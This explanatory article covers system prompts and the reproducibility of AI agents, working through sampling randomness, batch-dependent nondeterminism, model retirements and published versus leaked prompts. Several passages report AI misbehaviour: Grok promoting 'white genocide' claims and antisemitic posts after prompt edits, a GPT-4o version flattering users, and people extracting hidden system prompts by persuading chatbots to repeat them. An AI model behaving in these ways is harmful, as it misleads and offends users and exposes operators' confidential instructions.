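# Fixed and changing system prompts, and how reproducible an AI agent's behaviour is

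## What an agent reads before it acts, and what "reproducible" means

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a large language model receives before any user message. Developers write it in ordinary language to set the model's role, tone and limits for every conversation that follows. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions (sending an email, moving money, editing a file) as well as writing replies. Companies now use agents for decisions that affect people. The system prompt steers those decisions, but a developer can rewrite it in seconds, and some agents can edit parts of their own instructions. Whether a second run on the same case would end the same way depends partly on these instructions and partly on several things outside them.

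### One refund request, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to approve or refuse refunds, and its system prompt contains the shop's policy. The agent should refund anything within 30 days of delivery. After 30 days, it should refuse unless the item is faulty and the customer reported the fault in time. It should pass any case above $200 to a member of staff. A customer writes that her $80 headphones, which arrived 34 days ago, crackle in the left ear, and she asks for a refund.

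*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from the model developer's rules, through the instructions of the company that deploys the model, down to the user's messages. If the customer tells the agent to forget the 30-day rule, the model should therefore keep to the shop's policy.

The agent then works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a refund agent would work in much the same way. Ordinary software around the model assembles one long text: a system message from the provider, descriptions of the available tools (perhaps an order lookup and a refund payment), the developer's instructions, and the customer's message. The model produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it produces a request for the order lookup, the software runs the lookup,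 appends the result (delivery date, price), and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool request.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the set of tokens, or word fragments, that a model receives when it generates text. The context grows with every pass through the loop, so the system prompt may be a small part of it in a long job. When the context nears its size limit, the software can replace it with a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction.

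Many agents also have persistent memory, which is text from earlier sessions that the software puts back into the context. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file and load them again after a reset. Suppose the refund agent has a note from day 12 that this customer "reports crackling, left ear". With that note in the context, the exception for faults applies and the agent should grant the refund, but without it, the same letter under the same system prompt looks like a late claim, which the agent would probably refuse. An outsider who reran the case with only the shop's policy and the customer's letter could easily get the opposite answer and wrongly conclude that the agent was erratic.

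### Behaviour as a probability

Model output usually has a random element, so the agent's behaviour is best written as a probability:

P(a | model weights, system prompt, tools, memory, settings, task)

Here *a* is an action, such as approving the refund, and the bar means "given". The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The settings include how much randomness the software allows when it picks each token and how many times the loop may run. The model generates text several times before it decides, so P(approve) is the total probability of all the sequences of steps that end in an approval.

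| Term | In the refund agent | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model the shop rents | The provider; the shop, by switching models | Weeks or months between releases; minutes to switch |
| System prompt | The refund policy and the provider's own message | The shop; the provider | Seconds |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment | The shop's developers; outside suppliers of tools | Minutes, or during a conversation |
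| Memory | The note from day 12 | The agent; staff; customers, through what they write | After any conversation |
| Settings | Randomness, limit on passes | The shop; the provider | With each request |
| Task | The letter and the order record | The customer; the shop's records | With each case |

A fixed system prompt keeps one of these six terms constant, and the shop may not fully control even that one. According to Bolin, the provider's server supplies the system message at the top of the text, while the developer's software determines the instructions and the tools. An outside tool server can change its list of tools partway through a conversation. The prompt can also change quickly. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week in July 2025. The weights can be the steadiest term if the shop uses a pinned model version, a dated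 release that the provider promises not to change while it is available.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) models agents in nearly the same way, with each action drawn from a policy given the task and the agent's current state. It adds a second equation, in which the next state depends on the action just taken. The refund agent's approval of one request, for example, can be saved as a memory note that shifts its next decision. Tallam also ranks the parts of an agent by how well people can inspect them. People can read a file of instructions, compare it with last week's version and restore the old one. They can also read stored memories, but cannot tell from the text how strongly a given note will affect a decision. They can judge changes to the weights mostly by watching what the agent does. Tallam acknowledges that the scores behind this ranking are illustrative, but the order is hard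 to dispute.

### Three grades of "the same"

Calling an agent "reproducible" can mean three different things. *Exact reproducibility* means that the same inputs give the same output, token for token, so running the customer's letter again yields an identical reply. *Statistical reproducibility* means that the same inputs give the same distribution of outputs over many runs, so an agent that approves this request 60% of the time in March also approves it 60% of the time in June. *Decision reproducibility* means that the same inputs lead to the same choice, even if the wording differs.

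An agent can pass the statistical test and still treat people arbitrarily. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate this with an imagined airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when the agent always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. At p = 0.6 the score is only 0.04, close to that of a coin toss. When they ran 15 models five times per task on two sets of test tasks, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it, they found only modest consistency, and the newest models were not reliably better on both sets.

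An agent can word its replies differently from run to run and still act in much the same way. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, at the ordinary level of randomness. The final replies matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, but the sequence of tools was mostly the same, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. Runs in which the sequence held steady also tended to be correct more often, while variation in the details of each tool call made no clear difference to success.

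An agent can also reach the same decision by different steps, or follow the same steps to a different decision. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. One agent reached the same recorded decision in all three of its trials on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. With another model, the sequence stayed the same but the decision changed in three cases. The 84% may overstate the agent's consistency, because the test software filled in a default label whenever it could not find a valid decision in the output. Such figures also depend on the number of trials. An agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1 will give the same answer every time in 73% of three-run tests and about 43% of eight-run tests, so a claim that an agent is "reproducible" means little without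 the number of runs.

In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) instead distinguishes experiments that yield the same outcome, the same analysis or only the same conclusion. This roughly parallels the distinction between same words and same decision. Gundersen also reserves "reproducibility" for independent investigators who work from shared documentation, and uses "repeatability" for a team that repeats its own work. By that standard, a team that reruns its own agent has shown repeatability, and outsiders need the prompt and much else before they can show reproducibility.

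*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents carry a formal commitment at one of three levels: full, statistical or none. At the statistical level, a rerun passes if its character-by-character match with the original text scores at least 0.98 for code or 0.10 for prose. The paper reports an average match of 0.114 between models from different providers. At that average, text from an entirely different model would pass the prose test, and a refusal letter might well pass as a rerun of an approval letter.

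### Who needs which grade

An auditor investigating one refusal would like exact reproducibility, because a rerun could then confirm that the log is genuine. That requires all six terms as they stood on the day of the refusal, including the order record. Khatchadourian separates a live rerun, where the tools may return changed data, from a controlled replay against frozen tool responses. Even the replay needs a rule for when the agent makes a tool call that it did not make in the original run. If an exact rerun is impossible, the auditor has to rely on stored records. These must include each tool call's inputs and results, because the tool names alone could not show whether the agent looked up the right customer.

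A researcher repeating a study needs statistical reproducibility. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports experiments in which agents received identical simulated data and gave a yes-or-no conclusion about whether financial returns were predictable. For three recent models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. A researcher who reran such a study once and got the opposite answer would learn very little. They would learn far more by running both the original and the repeat many times and comparing how often each concluded that returns were predictable.

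The customer who appeals a refusal wants to know that someone with the same headphones and the same history would also have been refused, which is decision reproducibility. She can't learn this from a stable approval rate. If the agent approves her case 60% of the time and the appeal consists of running it again, she has a 60% chance of winning the appeal even if nothing about her case has changed. Companies have reason to care too. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares and ordered it to pay damages. Consistency alone would not have helped there, because an agent that gives every customer the same wrong advice, or refuses every refund, has perfect decision reproducibility.

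### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in what an agent does when given the same task. In the notation above, the task stays fixed and P(a | …) changes because another term has changed.

An agent's decisions can vary randomly between runs even when its underlying behaviour hasn't changed. If its chance of approving a request stays at 0.6, it will approve exactly three out of five identical requests only about 35% of the time. Two approvals out of five on Monday and four out of five on Friday are therefore weak evidence of any change. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) confusingly calls this run-to-run variation "baseline behavioural drift" and progressive change "behavioural drift". But the paper is right that the ordinary variation has to be measured first, since otherwise nobody can tell a real effect from noise.

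A change in the tasks can look like drift too. Say the agent approves 90% of claims for broken goods and 20% of late claims. With equal numbers of each, it approves 55% overall. If late claims rise to four in five after the holidays, the overall rate falls to 34%, even though the agent treats each claim as before. Real drift can also go unnoticed. If approvals fall to 70% for broken goods and rise to 40% for late claims, an even mix still gives 55%, and the shop's dashboard shows no change. *Agent Drift* (2026) counts unfamiliar inputs among the causes of drift, which is reasonable for someone tracking overall quality but mixes up two problems with different remedies.

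"Drift" has two other common uses. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses it for an agent that strays from its task within a single run. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines "memory drift" as stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth, for instance when repeated summaries turn a mild preference into a strong one. Memory drift can cause behavioural drift, but it concerns what the agent has stored rather than what it does.

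### The case for a fixed prompt and the case for a changeable one

The case for a fixed, public prompt is that people can check it and rely on it. A customer can read the refund policy before she buys. The same prompt applies to two people who complain a month apart. If the agent's behaviour shifts, investigators can rule out a change to the prompt as the cause. Rabanser and colleagues point out that even minor edits to a prompt can alter behaviour, and suggest that organisations assess the effect on reliability before each change, as aviation does with its safety reviews. People affected by an unannounced edit have no chance to notice it or object.

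But a fixed prompt also preserves its mistakes. If a new consumer law extends the refund period to 60 days, an agent with the old prompt will consistently refuse valid refunds until the prompt is changed. Such corrections sometimes need to be fast. Neumann and colleagues note that OpenAI updated a system prompt to quickly reduce the harm from a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. Personalisation also depends on change. The agent needs the note from day 12 to treat the headphones case correctly, and an agent frozen without it would be easier to check but worse at its job. Tallam argues that systems should adapt, and that the danger lies in changes that run deeper than people can observe. Publishing the policy also carries a risk, since a fraudster who reads it learns to claim that he reported the fault in time.

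How to weigh these depends on whether an unnoticed change or an uncorrected error would do more damage, which differs between a refund desk and a brainstorming tool. Whether a prompt is fixed is also separate from whether it is public. A company can keep a fixed prompt secret or publish daily edits to a changing one. Neumann and colleagues could trace the Grok edits line by line because xAI had put the prompt's revision history in a public repository.

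## Why the same prompt can still produce different behaviour

Outsiders can use a public revision history like xAI's to confirm that a prompt stayed the same between two dates. The agent's behaviour can still differ between those dates, and even between two runs in the same minute. The most familiar cause is deliberate randomness.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a process engineers call sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores:

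P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the refund agent's next token is either "approve", with a score of 2.0, or "refuse", with a score of 1.6. At T = 1 it approves with probability 0.60. At T = 0.5 the probability rises to 0.69, and at T = 0.1 to 0.98. At "temperature zero" the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

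A low temperature makes the decision more repeatable but no better justified. The model still favours approval only slightly, and a customer whose case falls slightly on the other side is now denied approval every time. Small changes can also have a larger effect when the two scores are almost equal. Changing the difference between them by 0.02 would move the approval rate by about half a percentage point at T = 1, but could reverse the decision in every run at temperature zero.

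Text generated by random sampling can still be reproduced exactly in some cases. Computers usually draw "random" tokens with a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. But the same draws give the same tokens only if the model's probabilities also match. *CoRun* (2026) points out that a model can produce different text for the same prompt even when users fix the seed and every sampling setting.

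### Why temperature zero is not enough

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, includes a test in which adding the same eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals.

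Thinking Machines Lab argues that differences in output mostly don't come from the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's cores finish their work, which was a common explanation. That order can change the results of sums, but the calculations that produce a model's output almost never depend on which core finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave identical results down to the last bit.

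The way a server does these additions depends on the batch, the group of requests it processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can handle one request's sum from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. The server may therefore do the additions for the customer's letter differently at 3 a.m. than at noon, and she can't know how many other requests shared her batch.

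Most of these differences are far too small to matter. But if two tokens nearly tie, rounding can decide which ranks higher, and the model then generates every later token from different text. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The lab asked it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with 1,000 tokens in each answer. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

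The lab fixed this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that involve such sums, so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software splits this sum into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the chip is. The new version keeps the piece size constant, so 1,000 earlier tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the fix in place, all 1,000 answers were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab requested 1,000 short replies from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. These took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step.

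Server load can change a model's final answer as well as its wording, though in one study it changed the answer far less often. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero and at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 (37%) and the final answer on 16 (1.2%).

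Qwen3-30B's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at every load, so an evaluator who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing unusual. The flip rate for refunds could be quite different. Claims on the edge of the policy probably flip more often than maths problems with one right answer, and clear-cut claims probably flip less often.

### Deterministic serving and its price

Developers adopted the fix quickly. Later in September 2025, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source system for running models, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. In the maths test by Xin and colleagues, the text generated in this mode never changed with the load.

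Deterministic serving is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request in a batch needed a deterministic result, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations and total output fell by 56%. Companies have little reason to slow down other customers' requests to give one customer a repeatable answer, and the paper suggests that the slowdown may be why people use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

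Several projects in 2026 tried to reduce this overhead. *LLM-42* generates tokens with the fast method, checks them against a computation that adds numbers in a fixed order, and rolls back any that don't match. *CoRun* pads each batch to a standard shape, because most fast routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. *BlockLock* also keeps the batch's shape fixed, without changing the standard routines.

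According to *Detent*, many fast routines already give the same result whatever the batch size, and results vary because the serving software switches between routines as the batch changes. *Detent* fixes the choice of routines before the server goes live. In tests by Xin and colleagues, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. The slowest results came from overloaded servers with growing queues. In two tests at loads that each system could sustain, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as *Detent*.

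*Detent* also works with randomness switched on. With fixed seeds, it reproduced 512 answers at temperature 1 bit for bit in different batches. In SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, the random draws changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method. An agent that samples randomly can therefore be replayed exactly if someone records the seed. But in the refund customer's case, an exact replay would prove only that this seed led to the refusal, not that another seed would have done the same.

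Exact replay also has strict conditions. Xin and colleagues say outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model, chips, serving software and fixed choices. The scheduler, which decides what to process when, and the cache of earlier calculations must behave consistently too. *Vosti* (2026) explains that careful arithmetic can't compensate for serving software that supplies a different input. An outsider who has the published prompt and the model's weights but a different graphics card may still get different text. An auditor with the company's cooperation could realistically meet these conditions, but a customer or journalist usually could not.

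### Pinned versions and retirement dates

This all assumes that the same model is still available. A pinned version keeps the weights constant only until the provider retires it, and the retirement date can depend on how a customer accesses the model. According to the copy of OpenAI's notices in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October 2026 but kept it in the API, the interface that developers' own software uses to call a model. Codex users who sign in through a subscription lost GPT-5.5, while those who use an API key kept it, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explained beforehand. Two colleagues with identical instructions could therefore get different models because they log in differently.

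The same split had happened before, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Before removing GPT-5.4 from Codex for subscription users in August, it told customers to update their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks (OpenAI, 2026). Scheduled tasks are a particular concern because they run unattended, so a change of model could go unnoticed for weeks.

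API access ends eventually as well. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (2026), a guide on a developer's blog, lists GPT-5.2 as deprecated on 8 May 2026 and due to shut down in the API on 10 August. If these secondhand dates are right, developers had about three months to test a replacement. After a shutdown, nobody outside the provider can rerun a study or a disputed decision on the original model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

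A model can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2026, OpenAI updated the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). On 29 October it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for some users. According to Releasebot, the change applied to users on the free and Go plans and those who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over once they reach their message limit, so a subscriber could get both versions in one day.

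Developers can avoid some of this by requesting an exact version, but the names don't always make that easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the default version listed there, "gpt-5.6-sol", has no date in its name. If a log records only this name, an auditor has to trust the provider that the model behind it stayed the same. Providers could also change a model without announcing it, and outsiders would then have to detect the change by testing.

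### Wording and format

Even with a fixed system prompt, the customer's wording can still vary, and models can be sensitive to it. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only superficial features of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capital letters. Accuracy on some models swung by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes earlier work in which reordering the examples in a prompt caused large swings.

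*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews many such results. In one study, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models across 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. Another study found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These are old models, and the problem may have shrunk since. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found that more capable models were less sensitive to prompt format, though still affected by it.

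A more recent experiment shows that a model can seem reliable across repeated runs of one prompt even when an incidental choice of words has shaped the result. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data on gene activity and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts with almost the same meaning. Depending on the model, the two lists ranged from nearly identical to almost entirely different. Yet each prompt could give very stable lists when the researchers repeated it.

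Anyone who tries to reproduce an agent from a published prompt needs the exact characters, including line breaks and formatting marks, because even a faithful paraphrase is a different input. Differences in customers' wording matter too. One customer may write that her headphones "crackle in the left ear" and another that "the sound is bad on one side". Even with fully deterministic serving, the agent could approve the first claim every time and refuse the second every time. To check that the agent treats like cases alike, the shop has to test reworded versions of a case as well as repeats.

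Clearer instructions may make an agent's behaviour more consistent. In Yagubyan's office-task experiments, consistency depended more on how well the task was specified than on which model did the work. If a refund policy defined "faulty" and gave the deadline for reporting a fault, the agent's decision would depend less on how the customer phrased the request.

### Small differences over fifty steps

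An agent that takes many steps has more chances to diverge between runs than a chatbot that answers once. If two runs agree at each step with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, they agree through all 50 steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so about four pairs of runs in ten would diverge. The probability of agreeing throughout rises to 0.95 if the per-step probability is 0.999, and falls to 0.08 if it is 0.95.

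The exact probability that the runs agree at all fifty steps is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, where each term is the probability that they agree at that step given that they agreed at every earlier step. The shortcut uses the same value, p, for every term, which gives p⁵⁰.

Assuming that runs are equally likely to diverge at every step can make agents look less consistent than they are, because divergence tends to cluster. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences in every ten runs. The splits clustered at the second step, which accounted for about half of the tasks with a Llama model. Yagubyan also found that most divergence came early. If two runs have a 10% chance of splitting at step 2 and never split afterwards, they have a 90% chance of still agreeing after 50 steps, or after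 500.

The chance of divergence also varies by task. If paired runs never diverge on half the tasks and agree with probability 0.98 at each step on the other half, the average per-step probability is still 0.99, but 68% of pairs agree at all 50 steps. Two runs that diverge may also still reach the same decision. If half of the diverging pairs in the original example did so, 80% of all pairs would agree on the outcome.

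The shortcut can also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agreement rate of 0.99 measured in short tests may not hold late in a long job, when the context is crowded or the software has replaced it with a summary. If agreement drops to 0.97 for the last 25 steps, only 36% of pairs of runs still match at the end. The rate may also come from runs made minutes apart on the same model version, and a rerun six months later could differ for more reasons.

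Assuming that steps vary independently also understates how far two runs drift apart, because it implies that they differ at only 0.5 of 50 steps on average. Once one run looks up a different order, its context contains different information, and all its later steps build on that. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that this variation compounds. Their measure adds up the contradictions between two runs from the same starting point, so it captures how far the runs diverge as well as whether they do.

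This variation can help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. In Mehta's tests, the models got 82% to 87% of questions right when ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41% to 65% when they produced four or more. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy, but covered only a little over half of the questions. The refund desk could do the same and pass disagreements to staff, though this would take three times as much computing. It would still miss mistakes that all three runs share, such as a misreading of the policy.

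### What a fixed prompt can support

The table assumes that the tools, memory and case stay the same along with the prompt.

| How the shop runs the agent | Exact | Statistical | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a model name that the provider may update | No | Only until the next update | Clear-cut cases, until the next update |
| Pinned version, ordinary temperature | No | Roughly, until retirement | Cases where the model nearly always picks the same outcome |
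| Pinned version, temperature zero | Not guaranteed | Roughly, until retirement | Most cases, but near-ties can flip with server load |
| Own copy of the weights, deterministic serving, recorded seed, same hardware and software | Yes | Yes, over many seeds | Yes for the same letter and seed, but a reworded letter may get a different answer |

A shop that rents its model will usually be in one of the first three rows. It can reasonably promise a stable approval rate while a pinned version lasts, but it can't promise the same answer to every customer with the same claim. To get closer to consistent answers, it would have to take close calls away from the model. Ordinary code could check the 30-day limit and the date of the fault report, and staff could decide whether a crackle counts as a fault.

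## Publishing system prompts: what is disclosed and what is left out

Most companies keep their system prompts secret, so outsiders lack the exact text they need to rerun an agent. Anthropic and xAI are the main exceptions among the large AI developers, though neither has published all the text its models receive.

### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in August 2024. The first batch covered three models, each with a prompt dated 12 July 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes*. Anthropic promised to add later changes to the archive. The published prompts have never applied to the API, so developers who build on Claude start without them.

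The archive now has a page for each model and keeps older versions of its prompt beside newer ones. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the page for Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt from 15 October 2025 and a revision from 18 January 2026. Willison copies these pages into a public repository that displays each edit. If a researcher tested Haiku 4.5 in the Claude app in December and got different results in February, the archive would show her that the prompt had changed in January, a possible cause she could not have found from the model's name, which stayed the same.

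Edits that arrive with a new model are harder to interpret. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes two edits Anthropic made when it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic added an instruction to attempt a request even when minor details are missing, instead of asking questions first, and removed an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumes that the new model no longer overused those words. If he is right, training had made the instruction unnecessary, and removing it changed the model's behaviour little. The same instruction appeared in the prompt for another model, Fable 5.1, in September.

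The published text is a template with a placeholder for the current date and time. To reconstruct the prompt used in a conversation, an outsider also has to know when that conversation took place.

### The Grok episodes of 2025

xAI started to publish its prompts after a scandal. In February 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt briefly censored answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, puts this in February 2024, but the Fortune report it links to dates from February 2025. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had acted without authorisation.

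In May 2025, another edit led Grok to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The chatbot told users that its creators had instructed it to accept this as real. xAI apologised, reversed the edit and again blamed an unauthorised employee. It then put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it would keep publishing them there, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

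The promise failed an important test in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". In a 10 July post collected in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison initially suspected that two lines in the published prompt were the cause. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had deleted the second line on 9 July, according to the edit history that Neumann and colleagues reproduce.

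On 12 July, xAI blamed different text, including an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence was not in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

Anyone investigating the incident with the public prompt would therefore have missed the relevant instruction. xAI may have forgotten to upload it, or may have kept it in a part of the prompt that it never published. A public repository contains what a company chose to upload, and outsiders need separate tests to find out whether the live system uses that text.

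Even the full prompt might not have explained the posts. Willison quotes a reader, Ian Bicking, who argued that no small change to the prompt could make other companies' models behave this way. If so, Grok's training was at least partly responsible. Web searches contributed to a related problem that xAI described on 15 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. A prompt archive doesn't record these search results. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis, and this time the company posted the edit on GitHub.

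### Who publishes now

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and xAI with publishing their system prompts. It found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. But Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat systems.

The evidence does not support "only". xAI's repository was still public at the end of May 2026, according to a listing in SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. Willison had written about it several times and did not explain why he left it out. He may have discounted it because the July text was missing or because xAI had stopped updating it, and it is unclear whether the files still matched the live chatbot by then. Anthropic's dated archive is still the better record for anyone trying to reproduce a result.

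Anthropic does not publish the prompts of its coding agent, Claude Code, or of Claude Cowork, an agent for wider office work. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's prompt secret but publishes the instructions for Codex with the program's source code. Willison could therefore quote the instruction that Codex should never mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. The French company Mistral also publishes the prompts of its coding agent, Vibe. A researcher who wants to rebuild a coding agent from public text would do better with Codex than with Claude Code, but one rebuilding a chatbot would do better with Claude than with ChatGPT.

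A provider can also keep secret the message it places above a developer's instructions. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 through the API for the current date, which he had not supplied, and the model answered correctly. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. Another user extracted what appeared to be this prompt, which set the default level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. By contrast, xAI's repository included the text the company adds to some API requests, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the online shop published its refund prompt in full, customers would still not know what the provider had added above it.

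### How much the published Claude prompts leave out

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, measured the gap between published and leaked prompts. They combined four public collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 companies. Anthropic had published 31 of these. The other 376 were leaks or reconstructions, which people typically obtain by persuading a chatbot to repeat its instructions. For five Claude models, the set contained both an official prompt and a leaked one.

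| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Share of published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

The last column gives the share of five-word sequences in the official prompt that also appear in the leaked one. If the leaks are accurate, Anthropic publishes about 15% of the text that these models receive before a conversation starts.

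Patsakis and colleagues also used a simple program to sort paragraphs by subject, based on keywords. Instructions about tools made up 17% of the official prompts and 57% of the leaked ones, while safety policy fell from 35% to 9%. Multiplying these shares by the average lengths gives roughly 500 words about tools in the official version and 11,600 in the leaked one. The paper attributes all of the roughly 17,000 extra words to tools, but its percentages suggest about 11,000. The leaked version also has more words about safety, about 1,800 compared with 1,100. Safety takes up a larger share of the official prompts mainly because Anthropic leaves out so much of the other material.

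Across the whole set, tool instructions accounted for 58% of the words and safety policy for 5%. Patsakis and colleagues also collected 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 concerned tool use and 56 harmful content. They conclude that people should read system prompts as configuration files, not as statements of a company's values.

For an agent, the configuration matters at least as much as the values. The refund agent's decision could depend on instructions about when to look up an order or what to do if the lookup fails. Someone who had the refund policy but not these instructions could not rebuild the agent with any confidence.

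In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) found that a leaked version contained 6,471 tokens of web search instructions missing from the prompts Anthropic published in May 2025. In April 2026, he asked Claude to list its tools and got 23 names, with descriptions that the official prompt did not contain.

The unpublished text can also make the official edit history misleading. The published prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. Fable 5.1's prompt omits this instruction, so a reader comparing the two would think Anthropic had dropped the procedure. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for ending a conversation. It attributed them to a separate block of instructions, one of several that the software adds depending on which features are switched on. A model can be wrong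 about its own context, and it may have learned these rules in training. But if its account is right, two people using the same model on the same day can receive different system prompts, and neither can tell from the archive.

A rule that appears in the archive for the first time may not be new. Fable 5.1's published prompt has a long section that forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics, and Willison connects it to a lawsuit that music publishers had just brought against Anthropic. Yet the Claude 4 search instructions that leaked in 2025 already banned song lyrics in any form. The archive alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wrote a new rule in response to the lawsuit or expanded an old one and moved it into the published part.

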